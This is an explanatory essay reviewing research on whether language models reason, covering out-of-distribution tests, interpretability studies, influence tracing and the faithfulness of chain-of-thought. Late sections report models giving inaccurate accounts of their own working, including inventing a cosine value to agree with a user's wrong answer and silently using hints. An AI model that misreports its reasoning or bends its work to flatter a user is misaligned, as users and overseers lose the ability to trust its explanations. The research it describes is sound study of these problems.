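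Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) give newer models a harder test in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.) The model has to discover a hidden rule made of many randomly generated terms, each involving three of 12 switches. It sees the terms found so far and 32 rows of switch settings with their results, and it must name the three switches in the next term. To do this, it works out what the known terms contributed to each row, removes that, and looks for the three switches that explain what is left. The method is the same with 255 known terms as with 15, but it takes far more bookkeeping.

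| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Without tools, both models fell almost to chance (1 in 220). GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.5, so whatever OpenAI fixed, its models can still fail at very long exact calculations when they have to do them in text.

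The last two columns are evidence that retrieval is not the whole explanation. The rules are random, so no stored text contains the answers, and the models had to produce a program that fitted the problem. They may have recalled the general technique, as the adaptable pupil recalled the proof about the square root of 2. Koplow and colleagues also tested whether having the program was enough for two small Qwen models. When they switched off code execution but left a working program in view, accuracy fell to about chance, because the models lacked a dependable way to carry out the method. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google told Quanta Magazine that people want an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call it reasoning.

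### Right answers from shortcuts

Altered problems can expose a bad method only if the method gives a wrong answer. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute looked for bad methods behind right answers. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), she, Beger and colleagues used visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. They asked models and people to state the rule in words as well as produce the answer.

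When the grids came as text, the best models gave about as many right answers as people did, but more of the models' rules relied on surface features, such as the numbers that stood for colours, instead of the intended idea. When the grids came as pictures, accuracy dropped sharply, yet many of the stated rules were right and the models failed to apply them. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract from text and understated their ability to abstract from pictures. Stated rules aren't perfect evidence either, since a model may not have used the rule it states.

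Shortcuts should be less useful in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error, and a model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that at least two people without special training solved each of the 135 games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%.

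ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models went wrong. In one game, GPT-5.5 noticed that objects moved as mirror images, which was the key, but then drifted through ideas from Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory too early. In another game, it decided it was watching some kind of timer and spent the opening clicking around to fit that theory. GPT-5.5's behavior looks a lot like trying to retrieve a familiar game when none was suitable, although people also start from games they know.

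Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. His *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The gap of nearly 30 points shows how much a model's score can depend on the software around it.

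A rise from under 1% to 79% in eight months is strong evidence against the claim that models can only handle tasks they have seen before. It is somewhat weaker evidence about how they cope with something truly new, because developers had eight months to train on similar games. ARC Prize keeps most of the games private, but the format was no longer new to the models.

### People and unfamiliar content

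People's logical judgments also depend on content. Jonathan Evans and colleagues (1983) asked students whether conclusions followed from their premises. One argument was that no nutritional things are inexpensive and some vitamin tablets are inexpensive, so some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. This argument is valid, but its conclusion is hard to believe. Students accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and only 56% of those with unbelievable ones. They also accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

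Content has an even bigger effect on Peter Wason's card puzzle. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people are asked which ones to turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but most people choose A and 4 or just A. When Griggs and Cox (1982) gave people a puzzle with the same structure about checking whether drinkers were old enough for beer, nearly three quarters solved it, but none solved the version with letters and numbers. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) found similar effects of content in language models.

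Humans also make errors like the kiwi mistake. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children added the numbers and answered 36.

A drop on unfamiliar material doesn't by itself show that a model doesn't reason. The gap between o1-preview's 92% and 47% on ciphers is not much wider than the students' gap between 89% and 56%. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but if o1-preview's gap ruled out reasoning, the students' gap would come close to ruling it out for them too.

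A more important test is whether the solver improves with help that doesn't include the answer. Someone who understands carrying but slips in base 9 should improve with paper and time, while someone who only remembers sums in base 10 should not. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 3 in 100 correct answers to 50 out of 50 when it could run its own code, as you would expect from a solver with a sound method and poor bookkeeping. The children who added the sheep to the goats needed a different kind of help, because with a calculator they would still have answered 36.

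## What happens inside a model between question and answer

The schoolchildren's method was clear from their answer that the captain was 36, but a right answer usually doesn't reveal the method behind it. A language model that correctly adds 36 and 59 may have carried the 1, remembered the sum or used a method no teacher would recognize. But researchers can record a model's internal activity while it answers and change that activity partway through, which an examiner can't do with a pupil.

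### Reading a quantity and then changing it

Each token of a text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer turns it into a new list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These lists are the model's activity. To find out whether the activity carries information about something, such as the colour of a piece on a board, researchers train a probe to predict it from the numbers. If the probe does well on new examples, the activity carries that information.

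A probe can read a quantity from a model's activity even if the model doesn't use it. Similarly, a speedometer shows a car's speed, but turning the needle by hand won't speed the car up. The probe may also be calculating the quantity itself from traces of the input that remain in the activity.

After taking a reading, researchers therefore alter the activity so that the probe reads a different value, then let the model continue to an answer. If the answer changes to fit the new value, the model was using the quantity. If the answer stays the same, the model either was not using the quantity or had another way to reach the answer.

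### A board the network never saw

In the game of Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network to continue lists of moves from 20 million random games. The lists contained only the squares where players had put discs, not the colours of the discs, and nobody told the network that there was a board.

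The trained network's first choice of next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained one. Memorizing games doesn't explain this result. The researchers trained another network without any games that began with one of Othello's four possible opening moves. This second network still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time in games it had never seen.

A probe could identify whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7%. On an untrained network the error rate was about 26%, so most of the information came from training. The researchers then altered the activity so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, from 2.68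 to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, reducing errors from 2.59 to 0.06.

Li and colleagues had needed a fairly complex probe, because simple ones got more than 20% of squares wrong. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the simple probes failed because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. When they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead, simple probes worked, and they could control the network's moves by adding and subtracting lists of numbers. A failed probe may therefore mean only that researchers were looking for the wrong quantity.

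Bender, Gebru and colleagues had argued that, because of how developers train language models, the text they produce doesn't draw on any model of the world. The Othello network had similar training, on moves instead of words, and it developed a model of its world. But that world had only 64 squares, and the training data contained only complete, legal games, whereas ordinary text is full of gaps and mistakes.

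### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues looked for internal steps in a working chatbot model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". It could have done this in one step if its training text often mentioned Dallas and Austin together. Or it could have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

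The researchers built a more readable stand-in for part of the network, made of 30 million features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. Tracing which features activated which led them to hypothesize that the model took both steps. They then tested this on the model itself. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, those for Texas weakened but those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it wrote something that wasn't a capital.

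Suppressing features can change an answer just by damaging the network, so the researchers also tried a swap, which should produce one particular wrong answer. They replaced the Texas features with California features taken from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The original sentence still mentioned Dallas, but the model now answered "Sacramento".

Each step is recall, since nobody can deduce the capital of Texas from other facts. But the model used the result of one recall as the starting point for the next, much as a person using Levesque's pamphlet adds twenty numbers by combining entries from a small table. The answer depended on an intermediate conclusion and changed when that conclusion changed. The model therefore did two steps of reasoning, in the working sense, without writing anything down.

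Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model used a direct association between Dallas and Austin alongside the two steps, so this answer came partly from a shortcut. They report that their tracing gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to publish. The example shows that the model can take such steps, but not how often it does.

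### Two paths to 95

The same researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a total near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using a memorized table of one-digit sums in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

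When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced its answer in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before. The model had calculated the answer with a method it learned from being trained to predict sums correctly, while its account imitated people's explanations of addition.

The model also uses this calculation when the text contains no written sum. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36), the year the model predicted. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A memorized answer to "36 + 59" would not have helped, because the citation contained neither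 a plus sign nor the number 59.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found a less tidy method for arithmetic in four open models, the largest being Llama3-70B. The paper calls this method a "bag of heuristics", or a loose collection of rules of thumb.

The paper's main example is 226 − 68. One neuron, a single unit of the network, becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range a little more likely. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron has only a small effect, but together they make 158 the most likely answer.

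In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough to get most answers right for any one arithmetic operation. The researchers could match 91% of these 3,200 neurons to a recognizable rule. There are about half a million additions with totals up to 1,000, so each neuron must help with many of them, unlike an entry in a lookup table. But the model still made mistakes that the method taught in school would have avoided.

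Interventions confirmed that the model used the rules. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95% on problems that fitted the rule, and by less on other problems. The remaining rules often still produced the right answer. With no neurons switched off, more rules applied on average to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but those rules pushed less strongly towards the correct number.

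These models may have had few methods available to them. Llama3-8B receives each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so 226 is one symbol instead of three digits. A person who had to subtract with a different symbol for every number couldn't line up the digits and borrow. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that reads digits separately might use a different method. They also had the models answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

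### Good predictions without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts well has learned the law behind what it predicts. They trained one on planetary orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly.

Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further to predict this force, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different nonsensical formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. When they applied the same procedure to a simple program that was given the true masses, positions and velocities,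 they recovered Newton's law every time.

A study of a network trained on orbits concluded that it had learned piecemeal rules of thumb. But predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing the forces that produce it. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits very well from the fact that they are ellipses, decades before Newton explained why, and training on orbits alone gives a network no reason to learn about forces.

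In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave similar networks exact coordinates instead of dividing space into 7,000 bins along each axis, and added some noise in training. When a network was given the last 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activity almost perfectly, and the force less well. When it was given only the last two, probes could read the force better than the ellipse. As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, a network may have learned something coherent that wasn't what the first researchers were looking for. However, this evidence comes only from probes. Nobody altered the ellipse inside the network to see whether the predicted orbit changed, so we don't know that the network was using it.

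Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three chatbot models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the positions of a planet at 450 times, with the force at 10 of them, and asked it to fill in the missing forces. Most of the results were poor, although Newton's law had surely appeared many times in all three models' training data. The prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, so part of the task was to guess which law applied. The result is therefore weak evidence about the models' grasp of physics, but a fair example of a model failing to use a law it could have recited.

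Their results on Othello are more mixed. When they retrained networks to output the whole board, the boards often contained errors but still had the right set of legal moves, which suggests that the networks had kept only as much of the board as they needed. This fits the earlier probe results, since an error rate of 1.7% per square comes to about one wrong square per board. But training on moves also helped with new questions. A network retrained to tell which colour had more discs was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network that had never trained on moves, and a list of legal moves wouldn't have helped much with that task.

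### Whether a collection of rules can reason

People also check a bill by its rough size and last digit, and we don't usually say they have stopped reasoning. Gilestro treats it as a warning sign when a critic objects to how a machine reached a result instead of to the result, though he accepts that a single such objection can be sound. Such an objection is sound when the method lets us predict where the machine will fail.

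Nikankin's rules depend on the premises, because changing 226 to 326 changes which rules apply. But one of their two weaknesses is their limited range. Levesque counts a strange procedure as addition provided it extends to any numbers, and a rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't extend beyond them. The table of last digits in Claude 3.5 Haiku does extend to any numbers, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5, however long the numbers are.

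The other weakness is that most of the rules contribute to the answer at once instead of building on each other's results. In the Dallas example, the second step needed the result of the first. Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed (4 + 5) × 3, it worked out the 9 and used it in the multiplication instead of giving it as the answer. A system that can do this can combine the rules it has to solve problems for which it has no ready-made rule.

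So whether a system is reasoning depends on how it combines its rules, as with Levesque's pamphlet, not on how many it has or how narrow each one is. By this standard, the two-step answer about Dallas is reasoning, Claude's addition is close to it, and Llama's arithmetic is a weaker case, somewhere between calculating and guessing well.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers can also investigate where a model got its method. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 5 million training documents influenced the answers of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The models answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line. They wrote out their working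 for the mathematical questions.

The exact way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, train the model again and see how the probability of the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do that 5 million times, so the researchers approximated it with calculus:

influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's learned numbers and L(x, θ) for its prediction penalty on document x. Training on x moves θ in the direction −∇L, which lowers this penalty. The matrix H describes how steeply the overall penalty on the training data rises around θ, and H⁻¹ shrinks the move in directions where the rise is steep. If f is the log-probability of the answer, multiplying by ∇f gives the effect of the move on f. A score of 1 means the document raised the log-probability by 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

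For factual questions, the models relied on particular documents. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. Answers to mathematical questions almost never appeared in the most influential documents, even when they were elsewhere in the 5 million documents. Each document also had less influence on these answers, relative to the answers' length and difficulty. A document that influenced one question about calculating a slope usually influenced other slope questions with different numbers, whereas the influential documents for factual questions mostly differed from one question to the next. Many of the most influential documents for slope questions contained a formula or code for calculating a slope.

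The models don't seem to have been reciting, because the most influential documents should then have contained the answers or the intermediate results. They don't seem to have been reasoning from nothing either, because documents that demonstrate the procedure mattered so much. The findings fit the example of the pupil who learned a proof about the square root of 2 and adapted it to the square root of 3. They also fit a version of Kambhampati's approximate retrieval in which the model retrieves a method rather than an answer.

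A document might, however, influence every slope question because it shares their vocabulary or layout rather than because it teaches the method. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) criticize Ruis and colleagues, among others, for not ruling this out. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical construction, so they knew which sentences had taught it. The examples with high influence scores were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the fact or construction.

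In a related check, Ruis and colleagues found that accuracy fell more when they removed high-scoring documents from the data for a later stage of training than when they removed documents at random. This supports the scores in general, but it doesn't show what the models took from each document. The researchers also chose easy mathematical questions, of types that the models could already solve at least 80% of the time.

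### Larger and newer models

Most of the networks in these experiments were small or are now old. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, was a lightweight model when Anthropic released it in October 2024, and a leading model of late 2026 may add 36 and 59 differently. The experiments still refute some general claims, because one clear counterexample is enough to do so. For example, they show that training on sequences can produce a model of a world, and that a next-token predictor can take an intermediate step.

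There is some reason to expect reasoning models to work internally much as earlier models do. Hu and colleagues survey research on what training for reasoning changes inside a model. Several studies found patterns of activity that control habits such as backtracking. Researchers can strengthen or weaken these patterns to change how often the model backtracks. At least some of the patterns already exist after pretraining, and reasoning models seem to learn when to use them. Other studies reach different conclusions about whether the training also adds abilities that the pretrained model lacked.

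The survey also reports that the layers that matter most for mathematics stay largely the same after pretraining, and that reasoning models don't seem to compute more deeply for each token. Their improvement comes from writing more tokens. If that holds for the newest models, a single token may still involve only a few internal steps like the one from Dallas to Texas, and the model has to work through a long solution in text that it writes and then reads back.

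## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A reasoning model may write several pages before it answers. In them it splits the problem into parts, tries an approach, corrects a mistake and starts again, much as a person might with pen and paper. These written steps look like the best evidence that the model reasons, because anyone can read them.

Training text contains worked solutions, textbook proofs and forum posts with phrases like "wait, that can't be right", and a model can imitate these as it imitates any other text. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't settle whether the written reasoning produces the answer, since the reward depends only on the answer. Written reasoning could help a model reach its answer without describing how the model does so. It could also describe a sound method that the model never used.

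### Following a ball under five cups

Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in 3 and 5, 2 and 5, 1 and 4, and 2 and 4. The ball moves to position 3, then 5, then 2, stays at 2, and ends at 4. Each step is easy but depends on the result of the step before.

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, using only the results of the layers below. If a model has to name the ball's final position straight after reading the swaps, it must fit all the successive steps into those layers, however long the list is.

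The model could save steps by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. A list of 1,024 swaps would then take 10 rounds instead of 1,024. But longer lists still need more rounds, and the model has a fixed number of layers. Mathematicians know how to avoid needing more rounds when there are four cups or fewer, but not when there are five or more, and most think it can't be done in that case.

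Writing removes this limit. A model that writes "3" can read it back, look at the next swap and write "5", so the computation for each new token starts at the bottom layer with the previous result as input. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found that how much this adds depends on how many tokens the model writes. For a problem n tokens long, writing about log n tokens adds little. Writing about n tokens is enough for the cups and for any other task that requires keeping track of a fixed number of possible states. If the number of tokens the model can write is any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is also a fixed power of n.

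The claim that a model can't do such tasks without writing depends on standard but unproved conjectures about computation, and the proof of what writing adds assumes a slightly modified transformer. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result for networks that store numbers with fixed precision. These theorems are about what a network could do with the right internal numbers, which training may never produce.

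They also don't require the text to make sense to a reader. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that written reasoning carries the state of a computation from one token to the next, and that its meaning in English may be a poor guide to that state. A model that wrote "pear" for position 3 and "plum" for position 5 could follow the ball, even though a reader would see only the names of fruit. But if it wrote "pear" every time, it couldn't follow the ball through a long list.

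### Dots in place of steps

On some problems, a model can benefit from writing extra tokens before its answer even if those tokens are all the same. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small model of 34 million parameters to search a list for three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in each position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three numbers qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, a model that answered at once was right 66% of the time, which is close to guessing, while one that first produced a row of dots was right 100% of the time.

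The dots are identical, but the network's internal activity can differ at each one. One dot can hold the sum of the first and second items and another the sum of the first and third, and the next layer can then check whether another item brings any of these sums to zero. To check that the model used the dots, the researchers froze all but the last layer of a trained model and gave it fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of the original row.

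This works because no pair depends on the result of another. With the cups, each step depends on the result of the one before, and Pfau and colleagues explain that for problems of that kind, adding dots doesn't extend what a model can solve beyond the limit it has when answering at once.

The model also had trouble learning to use dots. It succeeded when half its training examples wrote out the sums of the pairs. When trained with dots alone, it did no better than with no dots. It failed in eight of nine runs when the written examples were more like human working, in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Ordinary text is mostly like this, so pretraining may teach the skill poorly.

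Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 got no benefit from filler on standard tests, but some later models do, as Gemini did from the repeated "Let me think." *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two large open models. On questions that involve adding two facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a two-step task about the positions of letters, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 61% to 70%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which is consistent with the models using the extra tokens to work on the question.

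These gains are real but small. Filler can't account for most of what written reasoning adds on problems where one step depends on another.

### Search logs from the wrong maze

The maze experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that the content of the written reasoning matters. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They trained some models only on mazes and correct paths, and others also on logs of how A*, a standard search program, had found the paths. A* scores each square by adding the steps taken to reach it to the distance left to the goal if there were no walls, and explores the square with the lowest score next. A square 4 steps from the start and 7 from the goal scores 11, so A* tries it before one that scores 13.

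For a third group, the researchers shuffled the logs so that each maze kept its own correct path but had the log of a different maze. The table shows how often the models found a valid path after training on 500,000 mazes.

| Each training example contained | New mazes of the same kind | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| The path only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| The correct log and the path | 79.9% | 0.0% |
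| Another maze's log and the path | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The models in the last row wrote their own logs before answering, and none of them was a valid search of the maze. These models still did far better than models that wrote no log, though they can't have read the path off an unrelated log. The logs may have helped as dots do, by giving the network more computation. The theory doesn't rule this out, because its limits apply only to problems of unlimited size and these mazes were all the same size.

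Even the models with correct logs didn't depend on them completely. On mazes harder than any in training, only about half of their correct paths followed a valid log. Reinforcement learning on correct paths could further weaken the connection between log and path. In one model it raised accuracy from 56% to 89%, while the share of correct paths with a valid log fell from 81% to 43%. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University who also works for Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine he doubted that such training encourages models to write faithful reasoning.

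However, the researchers swapped the logs in the training data, not while a model was answering. The experiment shows that a model can learn to benefit from irrelevant text, but not that a model with a correct log doesn't use it. When only some of the training logs were wrong, accuracy fell, then recovered as the share of wrong logs approached 100%, so the content made some difference at intermediate shares. The models were also small and wrote coordinates, which is very different from a large model writing about a proof in English.

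### Steps that barely affect the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested larger models by interfering with their reasoning directly. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, stopped the model there and made it answer. Then they measured how far the probability of its original answer had moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well. The score for a step is

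score = ½ (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂|)

where a is the probability with the step as written and b the probability with the step altered. The subscript 1 means that the earlier steps were intact, and 2 that they were altered.

The second comparison matters because written reasoning repeats steps. In an invented example, a model writes "12 × 4 = 48" twice. Altering the second line may lower the probability of the answer only from 0.95 to 0.93, because the model can still use the first. If the first line is already wrong, altering the second may lower the probability from 0.60 to 0.10. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26.

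Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps hardly changed its accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead.

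"Decorative" may be too harsh a word for some of these steps. Students also write lines they could have left out, and a check that confirms a result doesn't change it but would have mattered if the result had been wrong. Some of the models' checks, however, didn't matter even then. When researchers put errors into the earlier steps and left a correct check in place, the model sometimes ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. Strengthening a pattern of activity inside the model made it use the check in at most about half of these cases.

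The survey by Hu and colleagues describes similar findings. When a model reflects on its work, it mostly confirms its first answer. The sentences that most influence the answer are those that set out a plan or deal with uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is approximate and best suited to mathematics, where changing a number easily spoils a step.

### The case against calling it thinking

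Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) draw on such results in their position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They accept that the text a model writes before its answer improves the answer, but argue that calling this text "thinking" misleads both researchers and users.

One of their targets is the "aha" that DeepSeek's developers noticed in R1's reasoning. A person says "aha" when something has just changed in their mind. A model has no such internal state, they argue, and the only difference at the next token is that the text now contains "aha". This is right about how the model works, but it doesn't rule out a change inside the network around the time the model writes "aha". The network's activity depends on the whole text and can change a great deal as the text grows, as it did in the responses where Boppana and colleagues found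 "aha" moments.

Their objection to treating a log's length as a measure of effort is stronger. They gave a model trained on complicated mazes a grid with no walls around the start and goal. A* would solve this almost at once, but the model often wrote an extremely long log, and in many cases it kept writing until it reached its length limit.

They also worry about how written reasoning affects readers. In a study by the same group, people who saw a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept its answer even when the answer was wrong. In another, long and rambling reasoning from R1 was the most useful for training other models, but people rated it the least interpretable.

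In place of "thinking", they suggest that a model learns to add something to its own prompt. For a task T, the useful addition PA is any text that makes success more likely:

P(success given T + PA) > P(success given T)

This fits approximate retrieval, but the inequality also holds when the addition is a row of dots or a correct line of a proof that the next line depends on. We can't use the inequality to determine which kind of addition a model is using.

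### Easy questions and hard ones

On easy questions, a model's answer is often fixed before it writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, found this in models trained to follow instructions. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a probe could predict whether a reasoning model would use a tool, sometimes before the first word of its reasoning. When they altered the internal activity that encoded the decision, the model's behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The text that followed often justified the new decision.

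Harder questions gave different results. Besides using probes, Boppana and colleagues interrupted models partway through their reasoning and made them answer. On difficult science questions, the models' accuracy rose as the text went on, at about the same rate as a reader's ability to identify the answer from the text. We would expect this if the written steps were producing the answer.

Sentences with nested clauses are another hard case. In "The dog the cat the boy owned chased barked", a reader has to keep several unfinished clauses in mind to work out who chased whom. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on such sentences. At the deepest nesting level reported for a Claude model, written reasoning raised its accuracy on hard questions from 18.0% to 58.8% when the events were plausible and from 15.6% to 60.8% when they weren't, so it still got about 40% of the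 questions wrong. The model gained slightly more on the implausible sentences, where guessing from what usually happens doesn't help.

The best explanation of the evidence is that models use at least some of what they write on hard problems. Extra computation could in principle produce a gain of 40 points regardless of the text's content, but in 2023 *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* concluded that extra computation alone didn't seem to explain the gains it measured. The theory gives a reason to expect this on problems with many dependent steps, and deleting Nemotron's most important steps hurt its performance as one would expect if it relied on them.

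When Quanta Magazine asked whether the model behind the May 2026 solution to the unit distance problem, until then an open problem, had relied on proof-checking software, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone could read the chain of thought OpenAI had released. The magazine reports that OpenAI had released only a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. The original text might support Bubeck, but a rewritten summary is poor evidence of how the model worked. The correct answer doesn't show that the model reasoned like a human either, because a model can reach a right answer by a method no person would use, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59 along two separate paths.

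### Working invented to fit a hint

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares a faithful piece of written reasoning with a false one. When a problem required Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and researchers found internal activity representing that step.

The other problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down. The correct answer is 3, but the model can't easily calculate that cosine. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model replied that the cosine was about 0.8, and that 5 × 0.8 is 4. The researchers traced the source of the 0.8 and found that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer.

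This was a false account of how the model found the cosine, but inventing it took some reasoning by the working definition. The model had to use the fact that the next step would multiply by 5, and find a number that would then give 4. If the user had said 2, the model would have had to invent 0.4 instead. The reasoning was directed at agreeing with the user rather than finding the right answer.

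Unfaithful reasoning text shows that a model didn't do what it wrote, but not what it did instead. The same is true of Claude's false claim that it had carried the 1. A convincing account is also weak evidence of what the model did, because models learn from people how to write convincing accounts.

Other studies have used hints on a larger scale. Anthropic put hints in test questions and found that models often used them without saying so. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found the same behavior in several families of models, and could predict it from internal activity before the reasoning began. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests make written reasoning look less faithful than it is. That seems right for at least some cases, because leaving out a hint is different from making up the value of a cosine. A model could accurately describe how it worked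 through a problem but leave out that it used the hint to choose between two close answers.

### How people explain themselves

People also use hints without mentioning them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an older experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord moving, as if by accident. Many then found the solution in under a minute, but when he asked how they had thought of it, most didn't mention the moving cord. One of them, a psychology professor, said instead that he had pictured monkeys swinging through trees.

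The professor solved the problem by turning a clue into a method, even though he gave a poor account of where the idea came from. Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people explain their own choices and judgments, they often report a cause that seems plausible instead of observing the real one.

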